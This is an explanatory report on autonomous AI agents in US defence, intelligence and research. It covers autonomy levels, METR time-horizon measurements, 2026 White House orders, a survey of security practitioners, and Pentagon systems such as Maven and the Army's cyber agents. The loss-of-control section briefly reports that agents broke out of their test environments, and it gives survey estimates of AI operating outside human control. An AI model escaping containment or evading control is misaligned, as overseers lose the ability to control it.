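# Autonomous AI in national security and science: opportunities and risks

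## What does it mean for an AI system to act autonomously?

An AI system acts autonomously to the extent that it is allowed to decide and act without a person approving each step. Armed forces have used such automatic systems for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. Governments are now bringing systems that can do a much wider range of tasks into defence, intelligence and publicly funded research. Most are built on a large language model, an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text and produces text, code and instructions. Developers connect the model to software tools or laboratory equipment to create an AI agent, a system that pursues a given goal over many steps and chooses its actions along the way. Officials hope that agents will read intelligence faster, find software flaws before attackers do and keep experiments running overnight. Acting without approval at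 each step makes an agent faster, but it also means that an error or a hostile instruction can affect more of the agent's actions before anyone notices.

In the United States, the same institutions often work on both defence and science. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, two of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, design nuclear weapons and also publish open research. The Genesis Mission, the federal programme to speed up research with AI, runs through the department's laboratories. Soldiers and scientists also use the same frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which a handful of companies train. Much of the knowledge is also useful for both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the example of a system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset and may also make harmful experiments easier.

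### The working cycle

*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that AI agents are new because they interpret their inputs and choose their own actions, whereas ordinary software executes instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. An organisation that uses an agent therefore has to trust its judgment as well as its execution.

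A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the scaffold, turns that text into action. When the model outputs a request for a tool (a database search, a piece of code to run, a command to a camera), the scaffold carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model as new text. The model compares the result with the goal and produces the next request. This cycle repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or text. On each round, the scaffold also gives the model a record of earlier steps, which serves as the agent's memory. Because every action passes through the scaffold, a developer can make it wait for a person's approval before carrying out a request.

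An officer might ask an AI agent to sort a day's intelligence reports and propose a response to anything unusual. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) describes a hypothetical case of this kind, in which a drone feed shows four vehicles, a foot patrol has reported a "small" convoy, and an intercepted message requests fuel for a different number of trucks. An older system would probably display the reading from whichever sensor had the highest confidence. The agent can treat the mismatch as a lead, send another sensor to look, read the results and revise its ranking. It can also take on a new goal in plain language partway through the task, whereas programmers of older systems had to anticipate each condition. Davidovic concedes that outsiders don't know how far armed forces have gone with such uses.

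An agent can work the same way in scientific research. A chemist might want a battery electrolyte that still conducts at very low temperatures. The agent picks a mixture, sends the recipe to a robot, reads the measured conductivity and picks the next mixture. A laboratory where software chooses the experiments and robots run them is called a self-driving laboratory.

### From advice to acting alone

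The CNAS analysts define agents partly by "minimal human oversight", but it is clearer to separate being an agent from being autonomous. A system is an agent because of its working cycle, while its autonomy depends on the permissions people give it. The same agent can run under any of four settings.

| Setting | Sorting intelligence reports | Choosing the next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The system advises | It ranks the reports and suggests sending a drone over the convoy. Officers decide, and give any order themselves. | It suggests a mixture. The chemist decides, and makes it by hand. |
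| It acts after approval (human in the loop) | It prepares the drone's orders, which go out only when an officer confirms them. | It prepares the robot's instructions, and the robot starts only when the chemist confirms. |
| It acts under watch (human on the loop) | It sends the drone. An officer follows on a screen and can call the drone back. | It runs one mixture after another. The chemist follows the readings and can stop the robot. |
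| It acts alone | It sends the drone and passes orders to nearby units. Officers read about it in the log. | It works through the night. The chemist sees the results in the morning. |

The big change comes when a person goes from approving a system's actions to watching them. A system with a human in the loop waits for approval, whereas one with a human on the loop acts unless the person intervenes. Watching therefore protects only when the person has time to stop the action. An officer can turn back a drone that takes minutes to arrive, but once a robot has mixed two reagents, it is too late for a chemist to intervene.

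The level of autonomy also describes an action more than a system. The same agent might search an archive on its own, need approval to move a drone, and only advise on the use of force. Saying that a system "has a human in the loop" means little without specifying which actions require human approval.

Davidovic argues that by the time an agent offers advice, it has already chosen which sensors to query, which reports to discount and when to stop gathering information. The officer who approves the response is therefore also approving the agent's account of the situation. She concludes that some agents used to merge battlefield data where lives are at stake cannot meet the requirement of human judgment, however the final step is labelled. Human staffs also filter reports for their commanders, so filtering alone cannot be the objection. The objection is strongest when nobody can reconstruct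 what the agent left out.

### Decision support, software agents and autonomous weapons

Public debate tends to conflate three kinds of system. One is the decision-support system, which ranks, summarises or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, places the Pentagon's Thunderforge project in this category. Thunderforge could combine data from many sensors and propose courses of action to military planners.

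A software agent goes further and takes actions, but only on computers. For example, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find, exploit and patch software flaws by themselves.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This is roughly the definition in the Pentagon's weapons directive. Such a weapon does not need a language model. For example, the Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has mounted on warships since 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile in its automatic mode. DARPA has a programme to train AI pilots for air combat beyond visual range. Whether an aircraft flown by such a pilot counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether it may fire without an operator's approval, not on how well it flies.

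The categories can overlap, because a planning tool may have agents inside it and an agent may direct armed drones. In its AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Davidovic, the Pentagon promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", a phrase that covers all three categories. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Confusing the categories causes practical problems. A ban on autonomous weapons would not apply to a decision-support system whose target list an officer approves in seconds, and people alarmed about killer robots can easily end up objecting to a program that patches code.

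### Why long tasks are fragile

Autonomy matters most on long tasks, because those are the ones people least want to supervise step by step. Small errors also add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task, then its chance of completing *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ. That chance is 82% for 20 steps, drops below 50% at 69 steps, and is 37% for 100 steps.

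If the agent catches and fixes a share *r* of its errors before they do damage, the chance of a fatal error at each step drops from 1% to 1% × (1 − *r*).

| Steps | No repair | Half of errors repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 500 | under 1% | 8% | 61% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors leaves as few uncorrected as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. In programming, repair is often the easier of the two to achieve, because code that fails a test produces an error message that the agent can respond to in the next round of its cycle. But repair requires a signal that something went wrong and a chance to try again. A misread intercept produces no error message, and an agent that checks its work by rereading its own summary may miss the mistake again. A chemist can usually repeat an experiment unless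 the robot has used up the sample, but a strike on the wrong convoy cannot be redone.

The assumption that errors are independent is also too simple. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failures had been purely random, they would have been spread more evenly across the tasks. Running the agent again therefore doesn't help with some tasks, and its average success rate is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular one.

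### How long a task can agents complete?

METR measures agents by their time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

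The figures rose steeply from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". METR needs tasks that a model fails to find where the model starts to fail, and METR was running out of such tasks.

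METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where the work calls for judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

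Outside checks suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons shifted by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for an AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

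Test tasks also differ from real work. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid labour, and that its human completion times fit a newcomer better than someone who knows the project. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences, including that very few of the tasks are "punishing". An agent can therefore achieve a long time horizon on tasks where it can recover from mistakes, which may not be possible in a military operation.

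Figures from inside the AI companies are lower. In November 2026 Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He puts METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to define task length, since a specialist may need a tenth of the time that a generally skilled programmer would, but the gaps Naam found are more than tenfold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute sets for an employee.

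Agents are nonetheless getting better at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These are a company's estimates of its own product, though they are not flattering. The breakdown by type of work is more useful for setting permissions than the averages. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users, so an agency that chose one level of autonomy for all three jobs would get at least one of them wrong.

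## What benefits and dangers do officials name?

Two US administrations have promised similar benefits from AI in national security but worried about different dangers. On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. Its title gives its aims as advancing US leadership in AI, using AI for national security, and fostering the technology's safety, security and trustworthiness. President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its accompanying guidance on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), Biden's memorandum "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting cautious governance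 first to putting speed of adoption first.

The Pentagon had made that shift five months earlier, in its AI strategy of January 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's judgment that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the goals its users intend. The Pentagon's leaders accept that their systems may sometimes do something other than what operators want, and consider this less dangerous than delay. Taken alone, the line applies equally to an office tool and a weapon, although an agent that misreads its orders does far more harm in a strike than in a filing system.

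### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump opens his memorandum by saying that AI can help protect American troops, make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians, and keep US forces technically ahead of their adversaries. He then blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption and for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". To address these and some other concerns, he sets out four policy "pillars" that assign duties to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other security bodies.

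| Pillar | What agencies must do | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Give staff the most advanced frontier models without delay | Rivals put better systems to use first |
| Adaptation | Draw on commercial and open-source systems from many suppliers | The government depends on one vendor |
| Assurance | Test systems, and make sure that no company or adversary can disable or alter them without approval | A system fails, or a supplier switches it off, during a mission |
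| Accountability | Keep every use lawful, and hold commanders and agency heads responsible | Officials use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance |

The worry about suppliers follows a dispute early in 2026, when, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount, contract talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of a system that troops depend on. A developer's power to block certain uses might guard against abuse, but the memorandum treats it only as a danger to the mission.

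Trump also requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. By that definition, an agent that works too fast for its supervisor to follow is not controllable, even if it is accurate. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, accidental escalation or AI agents. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, and it may cover those subjects.

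EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a response from a privacy advocacy group, dismisses the memorandum's promises on constitutional rights as lip service. That is a little harsh, since the memorandum makes named office-holders answerable for keeping AI use lawful. But the timing supports part of the complaint, because Trump cancelled the 2024 guidance at once but gave officials 90 days, until early September, to write new rules for AI in national security systems. The memorandum's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance also adds little to existing law.

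Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a separate order from June sets up a voluntary framework under which developers give government agencies and selected private partners access to certain frontier models 30 days before release. The National Security Agency, which gathers foreign communications and protects government networks, defines which models the framework covers. If a developer takes part, defenders could have a month to prepare before adversaries can try the model.

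### The September orders and the task force

Trump's order of 29 September 2026 credits AI with amplifying human ingenuity in science, medicine and nearly every other field, and it names no dangers. The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". In technical writing, superintelligence usually means a system that far surpasses people, but the order uses the term for everything US law already calls artificial intelligence. Trump's science adviser has until 28 November to propose a new legal definition.

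National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* describes a second order of the same day, which creates a single website for federal services. People will be able to ask it questions in plain language and, where agencies permit it, complete government transactions. The promised benefit of this order is convenience for the public.

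The dangers appear in a third document, a voluntary accord signed by Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies. According to El Nuevo Día's *Trump firma orden ejecutiva para que el gobierno use el término “superinteligencia”* (2026), the accord calls for risk assessments, outside reviews, and internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave. It gives particular attention to risks such as cyberattacks. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

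On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The task force first met on 15 October and, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, adopted its charter. It has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, so the report is due around 12 February 2027.

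The task force set up three committees at that meeting, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, leads the committee on reporting and response. His job includes finding ways for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, leads the committee on critical infrastructure. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, leads the committee on law enforcement and responsibility. David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's first AI czar, will lead a separate study of risks.

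The charter covers more kinds of danger than the June memorandum. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which draws on other press reports, the force's members will examine biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. They will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Their report must cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that officials expect industry to keep the main role in managing AI risks.

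The task force has already told AI companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Clayton says the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing. But they can enforce only existing laws, and the task force is still studying whether to make reporting compulsory.

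### A survey of national security practitioners

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners more than 70 questions and promised them confidentiality. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 87% of the respondents had worked for the US government or still did. Those respondents had served for a median of ten years, and almost half of them had served in the Pentagon. The rest were academics, technologists and private-sector experts.

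The survey is a poor guide to what US officials as a whole believe. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so the sample probably over-represents people who already regard AI as an important policy issue. All the respondents were based in the United States. They saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour those at the top, and 16 of them answered in an interview. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group that published a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, also supported the survey. The authors say they alone are responsible for the analysis, and they acknowledge most of these weaknesses.

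Respondents saw the greatest benefits for national security in cyber defence (78%) and in intelligence analysis and early warning (73%). Scientific and military innovation came third, at 34%. However, when the institute asked what AI could offer humanity, more than half named health and medicine, and about 30 people said AI would speed up scientific discovery.

On intelligence, respondents mostly focused on the shortage of human attention. Agencies collect more material than analysts can read, and an AI system could sift it, connect reports from different sources and pick out signs of a coming crisis. Many added that a person must check the results, because current models still produce made-up facts. One compared AI to an amplifier that can make a good analysis better and a bad one worse.

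The institute also asked respondents to rank their top three threats. Misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, appeared in 72% of the lists. Automated disinformation followed at 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual handover of decisions from people to AI each appeared in 39%.

Cyber defence tops the list of benefits, while cyber weapons are part of the most feared threat. Of the 42 respondents who answered the detailed questions on cybersecurity, 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for defenders, yet 57% expected it to favour attackers overall. Both can be true if attackers benefit sooner. Respondents worried less about new kinds of attack than about faster and more numerous attacks on weak targets, such as small water and power companies, which may be the last to get defensive tools.

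A smaller group of 25 people answered the questions on biological and chemical weapons. Just over half thought AI favours attackers, and 12% thought it favours defenders. Respondents disagreed about how much a model's ability to design a pathogen matters, since an attacker would still have to grow, store and spread it.

When asked what held back the country's defences, respondents most often blamed the speed of response (59%), followed by laws and regulations (48%) and coordination between government and industry (38%). One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Many also complained that the government lacks the technical staff to check vendors' claims. Trump's memorandum also treats dependence on industry as a problem, but it relies heavily on having more vendors to choose from, which gives an agency more bargaining power without helping it determine whether any of the products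 works.

### Loss of control and catastrophe

The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. Opinions were deeply split, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75% and answers clustering towards the two ends. Still, 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. They answered before AI companies disclosed that summer's incidents, in which agents broke out of their test environments.

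Fewer respondents, 26%, saw a chance of 10% or more that AI will cause a disaster that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Some respondents must therefore believe that AI could escape human control without killing that many people. The phrase "outside human control" can cover anything from one runaway program to a system that nobody can ever shut down, so the 33% does not measure any single scenario.

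The institute also prominently reports that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That percentage covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, so it amounts to about 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. The institute claims in places that most experts put the risk above their own limit, but its data do not support this. Of the 56, 45% put the risk above their limit, 16% put it in the same range and 39% put it below. Respondents had no shared limit. Of everyone who answered the question on acceptable risk, 35% would accept less than a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% felt too uncertain to name a figure.

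Their expectations about future systems add to the worry. The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032. Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would come first, with 39% confident and 39% doubtful. Several wrote in comments that the government has no procedure for acting on a warning sign. A minority rejected human-level AI as a basis for policy and suspected that companies use the idea to attract investment.

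### War, escalation and nuclear weapons

Respondents again ranked cyber defence (73%) and intelligence analysis (61%) as the top opportunities for military AI. They valued AI's speed, but the risk they feared most, which 62% placed in their top three, was that it would speed up operations until commanders could no longer keep up. That would defeat human-on-the-loop control. Weapons that kill without human authorisation ranked second, and the loss of US technological superiority to adversaries' AI ranked third.

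Respondents also doubted that the armed forces are ready to use the systems they are buying. Many named training and technical talent as the deciding factor, because staff who do not know a system's limits cannot tell when to overrule it. Others thought data mattered more than computing power or talent. Military data is held in separate systems that often cannot exchange information, partly because of secrecy rules, so an agent might act on only a fraction of what the armed forces know.

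False information could make hurried decisions worse. Fifty-one percent of respondents rated AI-driven information operations as a high or critical threat to decisions by national leaders. They feared influence campaigns that adapt faster than governments can respond, and fake intelligence reports that reach leaders during a crisis. If analysts then lose confidence in genuine intercepts and satellite images, leaders could disregard a true warning.

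A majority (54%) expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while only 7% expected AI to lower it. China's military interest in AI helps explain this concern. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul reviewed Chinese military procurement documents and found sustained interest in using AI to detect American ships and space assets. Ships and satellites are easier to attack once an adversary can find them, so AI that improves surveillance can worry the other side even if it doesn't control weapons.

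Ukrainian officials describe a more immediate danger. A joint investigation by The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde reported a proposed exchange in which Russia would give China combat data from Ukraine in return for AI technology. According to Ukrainian intelligence, the exchange has already improved a Russian drone now in use. This claim comes from one side in the war, but it points to a benefit of training AI systems on fresh combat data, which few armed forces have and simulations cannot easily match.

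On nuclear weapons, respondents feared an accident more than a deliberate attack. Forty-two of them, mostly specialists in defence or in weapons of mass destruction, answered questions about nuclear command, control and communications, the network that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders. Half were concerned about adding AI to this network, 21% were positive and 29% were neutral or had mixed views. Because so few people answered, each response changes the result by more than two percentage points.

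The officials' two leading fears were wrong or ambiguous warnings from AI and automation bias under time pressure, each of which 62% ranked in their top three. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. The two dangers reinforce each other, because a false alarm is most likely to mislead an officer who has minutes to decide and no independent way to check it.

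Several respondents could imagine trusting a program that follows fixed rules and lets an operator trace each result, but not a generative model whose every answer needs checking. Others worried that a weaker state might build a system that automatically launches its weapons after an attack, and that this system might malfunction. They saw the clearest benefit in arms control, where AI could help inspectors monitor treaty compliance.

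### Where officials agree and where they part

Of the limits on AI, keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons has the strongest support. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and almost every respondent in the survey backed the same rule.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
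| AI does not control nuclear command systems by itself | 89% |
| AI does not start military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
| AI does not run cyber operations by itself | 67% |
| AI does not escalate an operation by itself | 65% |
| AI does not use lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| Governments do not use AI for mass surveillance | 52% |

Support falls as the proposed limits move from nuclear war towards the uses in dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Respondents chose which red lines to propose, so the 44% who left out lethal force did not necessarily want autonomous weapons. Even so, many of them were unwilling to propose a general ban on something they ranked near the top of their military worries.

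Officials also agree that these systems need testing. Trump's memorandum requires testing, the September accord includes outside reviews, and about three quarters of respondents thought testing works well against catastrophic risks. They rated international coordination lowest, but 61% wanted the United States to seek arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

The sharpest disagreement is over how fast to develop AI. Clayton argues that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind would increase the dangers from adversaries. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports a television interview in which he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and compared AI to aviation, where the government promoted both the industry and safety. But aviation safety in the United States rests on binding rules and a regulator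 that can ground aircraft, so the comparison helps his case less than it seems to. In the survey, 38% of respondents wanted to balance speed and safety, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed, with only 2% strongly prioritising speed.

Respondents were also wary of combining great autonomy with general ability. Only 10% would prioritize AI systems with both, while 28% preferred highly autonomous systems with a narrow purpose and another 28% preferred general systems with little autonomy. Agents built on frontier models come closest to the combination respondents liked least, and the January strategy promises such agents across the Pentagon's work.

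Officials also disagree about how seriously to take the worst cases and who should deal with them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*, and said the companies must accept responsibility. Clayton maintains that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already address harm from AI. Those laws mostly help after someone has been harmed, so they offer little protection against a war or a pandemic. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the task force lacks a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer has asked whether it will produce concrete protections or only good publicity.

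## What has AI gained for defence and intelligence?

The US armed forces have adopted AI so quickly that some of the benefits officials expect should already be measurable. About half of the Pentagon's staff have tried its AI portal since December 2025, and commanders used an AI targeting system in the war with Iran. Most of these systems have little autonomy. Office assistants draft text, the targeting system proposes strikes for people to approve, and the Army's cyber agents need a person to confirm their work. A few aircraft can fly whole missions under human supervision. Pentagon officials have published many figures on use, a few on time saved and almost none on whether decisions improved.

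### Office assistants and the agents staff build

The most widespread use is office work. GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025, gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. It started with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026. All three are allowed to handle sensitive but unclassified data. Staff use them to summarise documents, fill in travel forms, and draft memos and briefings, and the person who asked for a draft decides what to do with it.

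Staff can also build their own agents. ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* (2026) describes a tool, launched in March, that turns a plain-language description into an agent for unclassified tasks such as summarising action items or drafting award submissions. A senior official put the number of agents at 100,000 in April. Google's count, in a Defense One page it sponsored called *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, is 40,000 in the first week and more than half a million since. Neither count separates agents in daily use from those built once and abandoned, and some agents probably do little more than apply a saved set of instructions.

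Officials count users just as loosely. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the GenAI.mil portal opened. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the new total as "daily users", while *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) described the same 1.5 million only as staff who use the tools. On 22 September James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, claimed up to 2 million users a week in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) put the figure above 2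 million.

At least one of the September figures is wrong or out of date, because a portal's weekly users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used it. Mazol's total is more likely to be the problem, since *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) had already reported 1.7 million users in early July. The most informative figure is the half million near-daily users, about one in six of the department's 3 million personnel, which suggests that many people find the tools useful enough to keep using them.

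### Models on classified networks

Much intelligence and military operations work takes place on classified networks, so an assistant limited to unclassified data can do little to help with it. Rogelberg recounts that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements on operational use of AI tools with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic is not among them because of its dispute with the Pentagon. By July, according to Edwards, tools from most of these companies were running at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's security categories for classified data.

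In September, however, Mazol still described wider use of frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks as a Pentagon plan. A company's tools probably get security clearance well before most staff can use them. Computing power is also scarce. According to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), Mazol told the same conference that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. He wants Congress to pay for government-owned centres under a programme called AI Arsenal.

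A model can summarise a secret report for a reader who then decides what to do, but the same model can also be part of a targeting system, where its summary may affect who gets bombed.

### From sensor data to a proposed target

That targeting system is the Maven Smart System. It began in 2017 as a project to label objects in drone footage, and the software company Palantir has since built it into a platform that commanders use to follow a battle and choose targets. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes how Maven works. It first combines data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models trained on millions of labelled images then detect and classify objects. The screen shows possible targets in yellow boxes and outlines friendly forces and no-strike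 zones in blue. Another tool proposes a weapons platform and a munition for each target.

Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. For strikes, Maven is therefore a decision-support system. But Davidovic's worry about what a system filters out also applies here, because an officer can reject a yellow box but may never notice a vehicle that the models failed to mark. Maven also uses commercial language models. Reuters reported that it included Anthropic's Claude, and court filings in June revealed that a version of Grok ran inside it during the war with Iran.

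Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Mazol. In March, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it a stable place in the budget. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that an agreement that took effect on 1 October opened it to every command in the Marine Corps. About 5,500 Marines used it in the month before an August training summit. Some of this growth has little to do with targeting. Marines now file their situation reports through Maven, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that it has taken over the work of "six, eight, ten" older systems and spread to logistics and budgeting. NATO acquired its own version in March 2025.

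### Cyber agents under supervision

Army Cyber Command has gone further by assigning AI agents to staff roles. Its Task Force Lexington began in April 2026 with agents for a handful of roles, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October, the command had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, with roles in network analysis and analytic support, according to MeriTalk (2026). Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said on 12 October that a human in the loop safeguards all of this work for now. People check the agents' output daily and retrain them when needed. The command then decides, task by task, what an agent may do on its own.

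The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* adds that the agents first practise in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and that, according to Eubank, none has "strayed" so far. This is limited reassurance, because Eubank commands the programme and the agents have had little opportunity to stray while doing basic tasks under constant checks. Eubank gave no figures for flaws found or attacks stopped, so the programme's contribution to defence is unknown.

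With Project Griffin, the Army is trying to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. It wants agents that respond to an intrusion by themselves, within limits that an operator sets in advance. The Army received 108 proposals in a week and on 16 October announced two winners, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* puts the combined value of the awards at $2.6 million, a budget on the scale of an experiment. The Army has not yet decided which responses the agents may make.

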